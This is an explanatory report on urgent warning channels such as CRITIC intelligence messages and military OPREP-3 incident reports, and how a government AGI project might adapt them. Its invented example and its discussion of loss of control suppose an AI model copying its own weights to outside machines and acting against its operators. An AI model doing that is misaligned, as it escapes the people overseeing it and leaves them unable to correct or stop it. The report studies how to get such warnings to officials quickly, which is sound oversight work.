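# Urgent Warning Channels for AI Danger in Government Projects

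## What an urgent warning channel has to do

An urgent warning channel is a set of people, rules and communication links that carries news of imminent danger from whoever notices it to someone with the authority to respond. The United States has long had one for intelligence about grave threats, called CRITIC, and another for serious military incidents, called OPREP-3. A government that develops powerful AI has a similar need. Suppose an engineer in such a project is watching a training run at 3 a.m. and sees the model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to a machine outside the project. The official who can order a response is asleep, works several ranks up and several offices away, and has never spoken to the engineer. The channel has to make the official understand the danger within minutes.

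*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government might safely run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. It recommends an emergency channel to the leadership from the technical teams working directly with the models, because those teams would be the first to know of a danger. How fast the channel would need to be is less settled. The worst case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. An AI might make itself radically superhuman within hours or even minutes, though the paper treats this idea as speculative but not refuted. Theft of model weights is another reason for speed, because it takes only as long as copying them and cannot be undone.

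A government AI project here means one that a government runs itself or that a contractor runs for it. A channel open only to officials would leave out contractors, who may well be the ones operating the system at 3 a.m. The Genesis Mission fits the definition because it joins the supercomputers, scientific data and AI of the Department of Energy and its national laboratories in a single system (Department of Energy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, web page updated May 2026). Its first-year cohort had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also contributing $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, 2026). Donating tools does not turn a company's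 own work into a government project, but its staff are covered when they build or operate a system on the government's behalf.

### Where the time goes

Escalation time is the time from the first sign of danger to the moment a person with authority to act understands the warning. It is the sum of several stages, most of which don't involve communications equipment. Somebody has to notice the sign, which may be one odd line in a log, recognize it as a danger and not a bug, and decide to send a warning. Somebody drafts the warning, and whoever has the authority to release it approves it. The message crosses the network to a watch center, an office staffed day and night that receives urgent reports and alerts leaders. The watch officers read it and work out whom to call. Finally, the decision-maker has to come to the phone and understand the warning.

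The table gives invented numbers for the engineer's night. In the middle column, the network is ten times faster. In the last column, the network is unchanged, but the shift leader can release a short warning without asking anyone else.

| Stage | Original (minutes) | Faster network | Shift leader may release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the sign | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recognizing the danger | 25 | 25 | 25 |
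| Deciding to send | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Drafting and approval | 150 | 150 | 5 |
| Transmission | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Handling at the watch center | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reaching the decision-maker | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Escalation time** | **240** | **231** | **95** |

In the original case, the sign appears at 3 a.m. and the official understands it at 7. The faster network cuts this delay by nine minutes, and even an instantaneous one would cut it by only ten. Changing who may release the warning cuts it by almost two and a half hours, to 95 minutes. Nearly half of that time is spent recognizing the danger and deciding to send the warning, so the next improvement would have to come from clearer instructions to the engineer.

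A real project's numbers would differ, and if its network were slow or broken, transmission could easily take the longest. But speeding up a stage can't save more time than that stage takes, so it makes sense to measure all seven before buying anything. Adding up the stage times also assumes that each stage waits for the one before it. Some stages can overlap, and much of the design of existing channels goes into making them do so.

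### Senders, receivers and two kinds of message

The originator is the person or post that first sends a warning, and is often not the person who noticed the danger. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026) governs urgent reports in the US Air Force and Space Force. It gives the commander of an installation, wing or delta (a Space Force unit) the authority to submit a report, which the commander may delegate. Trained staff at a command post then transmit the report on the commander's behalf. An airman who sees something alarming therefore needs at least one approval before a report goes out. To keep that step short, the instruction forbids commanders to delay a report while they gather more facts or find out whether another unit is already reporting the same event.

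The Air Force and the Space Force each have a watch center, called a service watch cell. Its staff monitor a live chat platform continuously and notify senior leaders at once. They also check whether a report belongs in a more serious category than the one the sender chose. They must not delay a report over grammar or punctuation.

Urgent channels usually carry each warning twice, first as an immediate voice report by telephone or live chat, then as a written record message. The Department of the Air Force calls the two "synchronous" and "asynchronous" transmissions. The Air Force's *515AMOWI10-206* (2025), a lower-level instruction, also calls the written one a "hard copy report". American diplomats worked the same way. The State Department's *Telegram Delivery Precedence* (2008), a handbook chapter for its communications staff, instructed anyone with urgent news to telephone the department's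 Operations Center first and then send a telegram to establish an official record. The Operations Center's number rotated through 25 lines so that somebody could pick up quickly.

Splitting the warning into a call and a written message lets the decision-maker start acting on the call while someone else is still writing. This works only if the people who get the call are willing to act on it. In 1967 a US naval headquarters in Europe received an urgent order by telephone but waited for the formal written version before sending its own message onward, according to the congressional report reprinted in NSA's *Remember the Liberty*.

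The sender also needs an acknowledgment, which is the receiver's confirmation that the warning arrived. Air Force watch cells have five minutes to acknowledge reports meant for the service's own leaders, and if they miss that limit, the sender contacts the next command center up for help. In the State Department's telegram system, the relay station resent a message of the highest urgency every ten minutes until the receiving post acknowledged it.

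The escalation time, however, ends only when the recipient understands the warning, which may be some time after it arrives. *ACP 121(G)*, an allied military communications manual from about 2004 that a later edition has since replaced, uses "acknowledgement" only for a reply showing that the addressee has received the message and understands its purpose. It calls proof that the message reached its destination "confirmation of delivery", which communications staff handle with the operating signal ZDF. State Department staff used the same signal but called it an acknowledgment, and their message-processing software could generate and send it automatically. An engineer who received such a receipt at 3:20 would know that the warning had reached a machine, but not whether anyone had read it.

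### Precedence

Messages share the same circuits and the same few people on duty, so a precedence label sets the order in which they are handled. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government and Public Correspondence Telecommunications Precedence System* (1978) still defined the US government's four standard levels in June 2026. It gives criteria for each level but no handling times. Two older documents, the allied manual and the State Department handbook, give official handling-time targets, but current targets may differ.

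| Level | Typical use (Code of Federal Regulations) | Target in *ACP 121(G)* | Target at the State Department, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Critical intelligence essential to national survival; command of forces in defense and retaliation | As fast as humanly possible, under 10 minutes | As fast as possible, at most 10 minutes |
| Immediate | Situations gravely affecting the security of national and allied forces; serious disasters | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes |
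| Priority | Important intelligence; major civil aircraft accidents | 1 to 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Routine | Day-to-day business | 3 hours to the start of the next working day | 6 hours |

A flash call or message goes ahead of all lower-precedence traffic. Under the federal rules, operators interrupt a lower-precedence call if they need the circuit and can feasibly do so, and they stop a lower-precedence message mid-transmission. Flash override ranks above flash, and no other traffic can preempt it. The Department of Defense's *Critical Information Communications (CRITICOMM) System* (2014) describes it as available to the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, certain commanders when they declare the highest states of alert, and other national authorities whom the President authorizes. The same directive gives CRITIC messages flash override handling.

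The ten-minute target for flash messages covers only a small part of the escalation time. In *ACP 121(G)*, the clock starts when the communications facility accepts the message and stops when it is delivered to the addressee. At the State Department, the clock stopped even earlier, once the telegram was available at the addressee's communications center. Neither target includes the time spent noticing, recognizing, deciding or getting approval. In the invented example, a network could meet the flash target and the engineer's warning would still take four hours. OPREP-3 deadlines are stricter in this respect, since for the most serious reports they run from the incident itself.

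How quickly a warning is received also depends on whether anyone is on duty. A State Department post with no one on duty had to recall a communications officer to the office before it could receive a flash telegram, and the rules allowed two hours from the first recall to the acknowledgment. The label "immediate" meant different things in different systems. *ACP 121(G)* has communications centers deliver everything above routine as soon as it arrives, at any hour. But under the State Department's *Precedence Designators and Addressees* (2007), an immediate telegram that arrived after hours did not justify calling anyone in and could wait for the next business day. A sender who needed someone called in at night had to use flash or a separate label, "night action immediate", and state in the telegram what had to happen that night and why it could not wait. If an AI project borrowed the ordinary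 labels without the staffing behind them, a warning sent at 3 a.m. might not be read until the next business day.

High precedence is useful only while it stays rare. The federal rules warn users against claiming a higher level than circumstances require, and the State Department required a written justification in the first paragraph of every flash telegram. It also limited flash messages to brief highlights, with the details to follow at a lower precedence. That limit would suit an AI warning, because a few sentences take less time to draft and approve than a technical account of what the model did. The existing criteria for flash fit less well, since they date from the Cold War and deal mostly with attack and national survival. An escaping model might qualify as "critical intelligence" or under "catastrophic events of national or international significance", but an engineer and a shift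 leader should not have to work out whether it does in the middle of the night.

### Channels that do a different job

Periodic reports also carry safety information upward. Department of the Air Force units send a situation report, a narrative account of their circumstances, by 0800 Greenwich time with data current as of 0600, so the information is normally up to two hours old when it arrives. For an AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals, such as quarterly, and whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount. These could resemble the scorecards that AI companies already produce for their models, and would help leaders see a danger building up over months. A dangerous capability that appears unexpectedly between reports needs the emergency channel, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse keeps that channel separate from the periodic reports.

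Dissent channels deal with disagreement, and whistleblower protections deal with the fear of punishment. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission process that Hastings-Woodhouse presents as a model, an employee who disputes a technical decision can put the case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Whistleblower law protects people from retaliation when they disclose a danger. For US government contractors it covers "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a standard that Hastings-Woodhouse thinks may be hard to meet for AI risks whose nature and timing are uncertain. A panel can take its time over a contested safety test, and legal protection mostly matters after someone has spoken, so neither gets an urgent warning to someone in the middle of the night. Protection from retaliation still affects escalation time, because an engineer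 who expects to lose a job over a false alarm will hesitate longer before sending a warning.

Public alerts go in the opposite direction, from officials to the population, so that people can protect themselves. An urgent warning channel ends with an official who can act on the danger directly, for instance by having the engineer's training run stopped. That official may then decide that the public needs an alert too. Urgent warnings and public alerts can share circuits, since the federal criteria for flash include "critical civil alert information essential to national survival".

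## CRITIC messages: getting a warning to the President in ten minutes

A CRITIC is a US intelligence message about a threat so serious that it needs the President's immediate attention. When the intelligence agencies began sending CRITICs in 1958, comparable messages took more than nine hours on average to reach Washington. The agencies aimed to cut that to ten minutes, and they reached that goal after a few years. New rules about who marks a message and who receives it saved the most time early on, and better equipment then removed much of the remaining delay.

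### Slow warnings before 1958

In 1953, the US government needed at least five or six hours to handle even its most critical intercepted messages, according to *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, a short official history from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Two crises in 1956 then caught the agency unprepared. Israel attacked Egypt on October 29, after Egypt had nationalized the Suez Canal, and six days later Soviet forces seized Budapest to crush the Hungarian revolution. NSA's director issued an alert on October 30, but it took seven hours to leave the building, before it reached any long-distance circuit.

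The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. By NSA's account, President Eisenhower learned of it 24 hours later. That autumn the intelligence agencies studied how they had reported a crisis between Turkey and Syria and some signs of Soviet military activity. Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a once-secret article by an official who had chaired a committee on the problem, gives the results. Staff had handled many critically important items as routine traffic, and these often took more than 24 hours to reach the White House. The average message of the kind that would later become a CRITIC took nine and a half hours to get from the field to the intelligence user in Washington.

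The President's outside advisers on intelligence reached a similar conclusion. According to Hatch's *DDE & NSA*, their chairman, James Killian, told Eisenhower in October 1957 that they had found "extraordinary blockages", some in reporting from the field and some at successive stops within Washington. Eisenhower asked whether agencies were duplicating each other's work. Killian thought the causes were overload and the lack of an effective way to prioritize messages.

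In July 1958 Lebanon asked for American protection, and US Marines were landing a day later, before NSA could adjust its work to the crisis. NSA's history calls this the last straw, after which Eisenhower set up the committees that reformed the system. But Hatch cites an April 1958 report from Tidwell's committee for the definition of critical information, so the plan was well advanced before the Lebanon crisis. The crisis may have hurried the plan's approval.

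### From the field to Washington

The committee defined critical information as information about a situation that affects US security or interests so much that it "may require the immediate attention of the President". According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson 1995), it should reach the President within ten minutes of someone recognizing that it met the definition. This clock starts earlier than the one for flash messages. In the invented example of the engineer at 3 a.m., recognition comes at 3:35, so the official would have to know by 3:45. The flash clock would start almost three hours after recognition, once the warning had been drafted and approved.

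A definition that broad gives little guidance to a radio operator on a night shift, so the Director of Central Intelligence listed specific categories in a directive called DCID 1/8. Field staff of all the intelligence agencies had to put the word CRITIC at the front of any message in one of these categories and send it at high precedence by the fastest means available.

The planners knew that field staff would sometimes judge wrongly, because they couldn't see related information held in Washington. They still let field staff decide whether to send a CRITIC, and had intelligence headquarters evaluate each one before passing it to the White House. A mistaken CRITIC would take up part of the night for some analysts in Washington, but checking messages in the field would have delayed every CRITIC, including the correct ones.

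The planners built the network on the circuits that already carried communications intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted messages. According to Hatch, these circuits had run around the clock since the Second World War because a crisis might come at any time. Louis Tordella, NSA's deputy director, expected at least 90 percent of CRITICs to come from communications intelligence. The planned network would also include 200 of the 245 places where critical information might enter the system, so most originators would have a terminal nearby.

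The relay stations were a weak point. At a "torn-tape" relay, a machine punched the incoming message onto paper tape, and an operator tore the tape off and fed it into another machine for the next leg. NSA's communications staff looked for commercial equipment that would let a CRITIC pass through without anyone touching it. They chose the Teletype Corporation's shunt box, which could detect a unique letter combination, such as ZZZ, and open the circuits all the way to Washington. Other traffic on that path waited until the CRITIC had gone through.

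Messages also had to be encrypted quickly. The KW-26, which NSA introduced in 1957, encrypted them during transmission at 100 words a minute, which Johnson says was almost twice the previous speed. NSA's original plan for the network also called for relay staff cleared to see intercepted intelligence, so that nobody would need to encrypt a message again on the way. In 1959 NSA had the armed services take on relay centers in places such as Japan, Turkey, Hawaii and Alaska, while it ran the central hub at Fort Meade, Maryland.

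Direct lines carried the message from the hub to all its Washington recipients at once. The accounts differ on the original recipients. Johnson lists the White House and most members of the US Intelligence Board, the committee of intelligence agencies, and says that military commands joined later. Tidwell includes two Air Force commands from the start, and says that headquarters staff evaluated a CRITIC before the White House got it. If Tidwell is right about the White House, a message could arrive "in Washington" some time before anyone told the President.

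By the late 1970s, a correctly formatted CRITIC automatically overrode all other high-precedence traffic at NSA's Fort Meade hub and reached every recipient almost simultaneously, according to CIA's *Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information* (1979). At the time, any US government official could initiate a CRITIC and send it to NSA by any sufficiently secure route, but only NSA had the authority and equipment to distribute it to everyone.

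### July or August 1958?

Some accounts date the system to July 1958 and others to August. The procedures came first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a plan for the network in July, and the Director of Central Intelligence issued DCID 1/8. Field staff began marking messages on July 21, using existing circuits. Johnson says the directive "jumped the gun a little" because nobody had yet briefed Eisenhower on the proposal.

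Tordella presented the network to the National Security Council for formal approval on August 27. It would cost $29 million on top of the $16 million already spent. Eisenhower asked the deputy secretary of defense whether it could be done, heard that it probably could, and said, "Let's do it." The resulting directive, NSCID 7, put the secretary of defense in charge of the network. Hatch gives July 21, 1959, as the start of limited operations, but the year must be 1958, because the system's first speed figures come from a memorandum from January 1959.

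### An address list more than a precedence

Tidwell thought CRITIC worked mainly as an "addressee group", a single label that stood for a fixed list of recipients. An originator who wrote CRITIC addressed the message to everyone in the Washington area who needed it. Many users took the word for a very high precedence, a sort of super-flash, and Tidwell thought this misunderstanding wasted time.

Some originators added extra addressees to be safe, but each addition meant more processing and delayed the message to its intended recipients. One addressed a CRITIC to General Nathan Twining, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Staff woke Twining in the middle of the night, and the proper recipients could not have the message until he authorized its release. Addressing it to the most senior officer had in effect restored an approval step that the system had eliminated.

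A precedence label doesn't specify who should receive the warning, so the engineer in the invented example might spend several minutes at 3 a.m. working that out. With a fixed list of recipients, somebody makes that decision months in advance and can correct it after a drill.

Tidwell also found that headquarters staff wrongly expected every CRITIC to be an "earth-shaker". Several categories on the list were signs of hostile Soviet intent that became critical only in combination. Only Washington could see the combination, so field staff had to send each sign separately, and many turned out to mean little. The system was designed to deliver such messages, even if recipients complained about them. The same could happen in an AI project with several sites, if each site saw one odd log entry and only a central office could see that the entries matched.

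### How fast it was

| Period | Time | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1957 | 9.5 hours on average | Field reporter to intelligence user in Washington, before CRITIC | Tidwell |
| First months, from July 1958 | About 1.5 hours on average | The same route | Tidwell |
| Mid-1959 | An hour or less on average | Transmission times at the end of the first year | Tidwell |
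| November 1959 | 24 to 29 minutes for most; about 11 at best | Origin to Washington | Hatch |
| About 1960 | 10 minutes on average | Delivery to the White House | Johnson |

Changes in the first few months saved about eight hours per message, and all the later improvements together saved about 80 minutes. Most of the new equipment came later, including the relay centers of 1959, so the marking rule and the fixed distribution probably account for most of the first gain. This comparison calls for some caution because the two averages cover different sets of messages. The 1957 study covered items from a crisis that were known afterward to have mattered. The later figures cover only messages that somebody marked CRITIC, so they omit any item whose originator failed to recognize its importance, however late it arrived.

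The averages also include some very slow messages. Hatch reports that in the early period most CRITICs arrived in less than an hour but the average was an hour and a half, so the rest must have averaged more than two hours. An AI project measuring its own channel should look at the slowest tenth of its warnings as well as the average.

Accounts of when the system met its target differ by at most a year or two. Johnson writes that the average had fallen to ten minutes two years after the early days, while Hatch places the desired improvement in the early 1960s, under President Kennedy. In 1959 Eisenhower's advisers thought NSA could not complete the network by its target date of October 1961, but according to NSA's own history, it did.

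Long messages were one reason for the slow start. CRITICs of several hundred groups were common, and one ran to about 3,000. A group is a word or a block of code, so counting each as one word gives a rough transmission time:

- At 60 words a minute, 3,000 groups take 50 minutes.
- At 100 words a minute, they take 30 minutes.

Even if every other stage took no time, a message could meet the ten-minute target only if it had at most 600 groups at 60 words a minute, or 1,000 at 100. Torn-tape relays added to the delay. If the operator at each relay waited for the complete tape before sending it on, a route with two relays would transmit a 3,000-group message three times, which would take two and a half hours at 60 words a minute and an hour and a half at 100. The shunt box removed the repetition but reserved the path for the CRITIC. At 100 words a minute, a 3,000-group message could therefore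 hold up everything behind it for half an hour, compared with 24 seconds for a 40-word warning.

Tidwell's solution was to send a series of short messages as the situation developed. Modern networks send text almost instantly, but short messages are still quicker to write and read.

In a number of important countries, including those behind the Iron Curtain, the United States could not run its own communications and had to use commercial or state telegraph services, which ignored American precedence labels. A CRITIC from one of these countries could therefore lose its speed advantage before it reached an American circuit, and the system's designers could not prevent this. Some of these governments might have allowed American circuits in exchange for the same right in the United States, but US policy did not permit that.

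These figures also come from mostly ordinary operation. The CRITIC messages about the *Pueblo*, a spy ship that North Korea seized in 1968, put the system under far more strain.

### The rules since 2015

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the current rules in Intelligence Community Directive 190 (ICD 190), *Critical Information (CRITIC)*. The directive took effect in February 2015 and replaced DCID 7/4. It defines critical information as information about possible threats to national security so significant that they need the immediate attention of the President and the National Security Council. It does not include the ten-minute target. The NSA's director sets the detailed handling procedures in a separate handbook.

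Any US government official in the intelligence community may originate a CRITIC. The information may be classified or unclassified. If all of it is unclassified, the official should originate a CRITIC only if the President and the Council are unlikely to have the information already, which keeps intelligence staff from using the system to forward news reports.

The directive gives examples of events that qualify:

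- **Hostile acts**, such as an attack on US forces outside a war zone, the outbreak of a war that touches vital US interests, the hostile use of weapons of mass destruction, or a cyberattack that affects command and control or essential services.
- **Terrorist acts**, including the assassination or kidnapping of US officials or world leaders.
- **Political disruption**, such as an upheaval in a country closely linked to vital US interests, or foreign forces entering a civil war.
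- **Immediate major crises** of a humanitarian, environmental or economic kind, including those to which a cyberattack contributes.

An event that wouldn't normally qualify may do so if it is closely linked to another matter of considerable significance. Tidwell makes a similar point about patterns, but here the reporting agency is supposed to see the link.

The most useful rule for originators is to issue the CRITIC even if they lack confirmation or are unsure whether the event meets the threshold or the information is valid. The rule makes sense only because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed warning, and because later messages can correct an early one. It also gives originators some protection if they send a mistaken CRITIC in good faith, since they can point to a written instruction to send it.

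An AI project could not adopt these rules unchanged. If the engineer in the invented example worked for a contractor, they could not originate a CRITIC. Neither could a Department of Energy researcher outside the department's intelligence office. Both would first have to find an intelligence official and persuade that person to send one. The 1979 rule would have allowed the researcher to originate one, if they were a government official, but not the contractor's engineer. None of the listed events mentions AI. A model that copied itself to outside machines would fit most easily under "malicious cyber activity", if someone was willing to call its behavior malicious. Under the rule about doubt, an intelligence official who was unsure should still send the warning, but the engineer would have lost time reaching that official.

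The name can also cause confusion. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) pointed out that the military's dictionary at the time used CRITIC as the abbreviation for "critical information," meaning facts about friendly forces that an enemy would want to know. An AI project choosing a code word would do well to check that nobody else on the distribution list already uses it for something else.

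ICD 190 still appears to be in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed it in July 2026, and ODNI describes its policy library as a list of its "active, unclassified policies". According to a notice there, all intelligence community policies are under review. The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, marks other directives as rescinded or withdrawn, some as recently as January 2025, but not ICD 190.

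### September 11, 2001

The CRITIC of September 11, 2001 is hard to square with the claim in NSA's history that the system has given timely warning to every President since Eisenhower. The fullest account is *Chaos Theory*, a blog article by a former staff member of both the congressional inquiry and the 9/11 Commission, who worked from records that NSA had released. The times come from the message headers, so they are fairly reliable. Most of the contents are missing because the original came from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, which is not subject to the US Freedom of Information Act.

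| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 a.m. | First aircraft hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:03 | Second aircraft hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:37 | Third aircraft hits the Pentagon |
| 9:49 | NORAD issues a CRITIC of two or three lines |
| 9:52 | NSA retransmits it |
| 10:14 | NSA sends a first follow-up |
| 10:48 | NSA sends a second and final follow-up |

The CRITIC came 63 minutes after the first crash and 12 minutes after the one at the Pentagon. NSA relayed it in three minutes, which suggests that the system worked about as well as its designers had hoped. Almost all of the delay came before NORAD issued the message. It is unclear how much of that delay was avoidable, because the released records don't show what the CRITIC was about. It may have concerned a later report, such as another suspected hijacking, in which case the delay should be measured from that report.

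The CIA had already opened a secure conference call between the main watch centers in Washington, probably at about 9:13, more than half an hour before the CRITIC. The Pentagon's command center held its own call. The Department of Defense's transcript, *Air Threat Conference and DDO Conference*, begins with staff referring to two crashed aircraft, which suggests that they opened the call before they knew about the Pentagon crash. The attacks were also on live television, so a written message could add little unless it contained something that the people on the calls didn't know.

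*Chaos Theory*, whose author read this CRITIC during the congressional inquiry, describes it from memory as inaccurate, as many CRITICs are. NSA opened another conference call at about 10:13 a.m., apparently to ask other agencies for more information about the CRITIC. NSA's notes from the call include a report that a hijacked Boeing 767 from New York was heading for Washington and that two F-16 fighters had intercepted it. At 12:21 p.m., almost three hours after American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon, an NSA desk was still passing on a report that the plane had possibly crashed near the Kentucky-Ohio border.

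The follow-ups let NSA correct the record, and the summary it issued two days later no longer mentioned an interception. Tidwell had recommended much the same sequence, a short first message with others to follow. The weakness of this sequence on September 11 was that the first follow-up came 25 minutes after the original. Until then, anyone who wanted to act on the CRITIC had only two or three unconfirmed lines to go on.

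## Military incident reports: code words, deadlines and drills

CRITIC carries intelligence about threats. When a serious incident or other significant event occurs in a US military unit, the commander sends a report called an OPREP-3 up the chain of command by a set deadline. The most serious OPREP-3 reports are due within five minutes, whereas the current CRITIC directive sets no time limit.

The basic rules are in a Joint Staff manual, CJCSM 3150.03E, dated February 2022. It doesn't appear to be public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manuals* page includes a companion manual on situation monitoring but not this one. Outsiders therefore know the system mainly through the rules each service publishes for its own units. On July 1, 2026, the Department of the Air Force issued its current instruction, which replaced the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Reporting (OPREP)* (2018) and relaxed some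 of the rules.

### Code words and deadlines

Most OPREP-3 reports carry a flagword, a code word that shows how serious the report is and who must get it. A PINNACLE report covers an event of national interest and goes through the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's main watch center, to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense). PINNACLE NUCFLASH marks an event that could create a risk of nuclear war. BEELINE reports go only to the leaders of the Air Force and Space Force. The same leaders receive less pressing matters in a report called commander's critical information.

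Under the U.S. Air Force's 2018 manual, an unscheduled missile launch is a NUCFLASH, and so is an unexplained incident that may have been a nuclear detonation. An event rises from BEELINE to PINNACLE if it leads to a higher level of military action, affects international relations, or gets immediate and widespread news coverage. Some flagwords are narrower. PINNACLE EMPTY QUIVER means the seizure, theft or loss of a U.S. nuclear weapon, so a watch officer knows roughly what has happened before reading the first sentence. An AI project could have a similar word for stolen model weights.

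Lower commands run their own reporting systems, but the Department of the Air Force doesn't let them use PINNACLE or BEELINE for local reports. A watch officer who sees either word can therefore be confident that the report is meant for the highest levels of command.

| Report | Voice report (telephone or live chat) | Record message |
|---|---|---|
| PINNACLE NUCFLASH | 5 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
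| PINNACLE | 15 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from the incident |
| BEELINE | 30 minutes from the incident | 1 hour from acknowledgment of the voice report |
| Commander's critical information | 30 minutes from the incident | 4 hours from acknowledgment of the voice report |
| WHITE PINNACLE (drill) | 20 minutes from the incident | None |

The 2026 instruction calls these times "timing goals", while the 2018 manual called them requirements. The BEELINE deadlines are also longer. In 2018 the voice report was due within 15 minutes and the record message within an hour of the incident. Now a unit can take 30 minutes to send the voice report, wait five minutes for an acknowledgment and take another hour to send the record message, a total of 95 minutes. The instruction gives no reason for the change.

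The services have never agreed on how fast a report below the national level should be. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Operations Event/Incident Report (OPREP-3) Reporting* (2013) compares their deadlines that year. The Navy wanted a voice report within 5 minutes, the Air Force within 15 and the Marines within 30, while the Army asked for one "immediately". Record messages were due within one hour in the Navy and Air Force, six in the Marines, and 12 or 24 in the Army. These deadlines seem to reflect each headquarters' habits more than measurement, so an AI project shouldn't treat any of them as proven.

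### One incident from first report to last

Suppose an Air Force wing is flying an unarmed drone near a foreign border, and at 2:00 a.m. the crew loses contact with it. After trying for six minutes to restore the link, they call the wing's command post. The controller on duty looks up the event in the reporting matrix, which lists reportable events and the type of report each requires. The matrix is on a restricted military website, so classifying a lost drone as BEELINE is an assumption here.

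The wing commander is the first commander to know, so this wing must report. The commander approves a report by phone. At 2:14, 16 minutes before the deadline, the controller types one line into the Air Force watch cell's chat room, giving the time and place and saying that the wing has lost contact with a drone. The watch cell acknowledges at 2:17, so the record message is due at 3:17. The controller posts it at 3:00, with the drone's type, tail number and last known heading, and tells the watch cell.

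At 3:20 a radar station calls to say that the drone crossed the border at 3:12. The incident now affects relations with another country, which makes it a PINNACLE. The wing sends a new initial report at the higher level instead of amending its BEELINE. The new report repeats everything the wing has already reported, because readers at the national level may not have seen any of it. At 3:29 the controller posts the report in the National Military Command Center's classified chat room and immediately phones the Joint Staff's operations directorate. The post gives everyone in the chat room the same text at once, and the call makes sure that somebody is reading it.

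The PINNACLE record message goes out at 4:10 by classified email and the military's message system, and the BEELINE closes automatically. At 5:30 the wing sends a follow-up reporting that border guards have found the wreckage. It contains only the new information, so nobody has to compare it with earlier versions. At 6:15 the wing notices a wrong digit in the tail number and sends a corrected copy, with a line at the end stating what has changed. Two days later a final report closes the case. A unit that can't get the missing facts within seven days must send a final report anyway, unless the watch cell grants an extension.

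If the crew had regained contact at 2:20 and the event had turned out not to be reportable, the wing would have had to tell only the watch cell and its major command (the next large headquarters above it). The Department of the Air Force instruction sets no penalty for a report that is later withdrawn. A controller who can withdraw a report in one line has less reason to wait for certainty before sending the first message.

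### Rules against waiting

Air Force units are not allowed to wait for more facts, so a first report can be very short. Under the 2018 manual, it could be a single line. The U.S. Marine Corps asks for slightly more: the date, time and place, the people or units involved, and a general description. Under its order, "it is more important to report an incident has occurred" than to report everything at once.

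Some thresholds depend on facts that nobody can know in the first half hour. Marine units, for example, must report incidents that cause $200,000 or more in property damage, but a reliable estimate might take days. The order therefore has commanders report any incident that could reach the threshold. An AI project would face the same problem if it set its trigger at a certain share of the model's weights leaving the building, because an engineer would see the transfer long before knowing how much had been taken.

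The 2018 manual required the first command post to check the chat room for an existing report from another unit, but its next sentence banned any delay for such research. The 2026 instruction keeps only the ban. If two units report the same event, the watch cell chooses one of them to send the follow-ups. Sorting out a duplicate takes the watch cell a little time, but if each unit assumes the other has reported, there may be no report at all.

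The Department of the Air Force bans delaying reports over grammar. It also tells units to use the most serious entry when an event fits several in the matrix, and to list the others at the end, so the controller and the commander don't need to agree on which fits best.

The 2026 instruction omits two useful rules from 2018. The first barred major commands from requiring units to get their approval, or a quality check, before reporting to the watch cell. The second barred watch officers from refusing a report, though they could advise the unit that it belonged under a different heading. Units still report straight to the watch cell, so practice may not have changed. An AI project that borrowed from the new text would benefit from restoring both rules, because a headquarters embarrassed by a report has a motive to ask for another draft.

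The 2018 manual also kept speculation about causes and witnesses' opinions out of reports. That makes sense after a plane crash, when the wreckage is plain to see and investigators will spend months on the cause. It would work badly for AI, because an engineer who sees a model copying files may have little to report except a suspicion about why, and the official needs to hear it. A report form for AI incidents should have a line for the sender's best guess, marked as a guess.

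### When nobody answers

The watch cell and the major command's center must each acknowledge BEELINE and commander's critical information reports within five minutes. The limit applies to both the voice report and the record message. The sender also goes to the major command's center for help. In the drone example, the controller posted the report at 2:14 and would have started calling at 2:19 if no one had acknowledged it.

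Under the rule, a controller who gets no acknowledgment within five minutes must try another route, so the controller doesn't have to interpret silence. Without a time limit, the controller might assume that the watch officers had read the message and were busy acting on it. A unit that took its full 30 minutes to send the first report would start trying another route 35 minutes after the incident, so the acknowledgment limit helps most when the first report goes out early.

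The office that the sender is supposed to call is one of the two that failed to answer. If that office is the one with the problem, the instruction names no third office and sets no second time limit. Under a general rule for outages, the unit uses whatever classified means it has to reach its major command and the watch cell.

The 2026 instruction sets no five-minute limit for PINNACLE reports. The immediate phone call serves much of the same purpose, since a caller knows at once whether anyone has picked up. The U.S. Air Force had a more specific backup in 2018. The watch cell immediately relayed PINNACLE reports to the National Military Command Center, whatever had failed. For reports due within five minutes, it connected the center to the reporting unit's own call so that nobody had to repeat the message. An AI project could write that arrangement into its procedures, as it needs only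 a conference line and a watch officer who knows how to use it.

### Drills that test part of the channel

The military practices PINNACLE reporting with an exercise called WHITE PINNACLE. A combatant command (a joint headquarters that directs US forces in a region or a field such as transportation) picks the units and the start time and sends each unit a message. The unit has to report to the National Military Command Center within the standard 20 minutes, using the same chat room and phone call as in a real PINNACLE.

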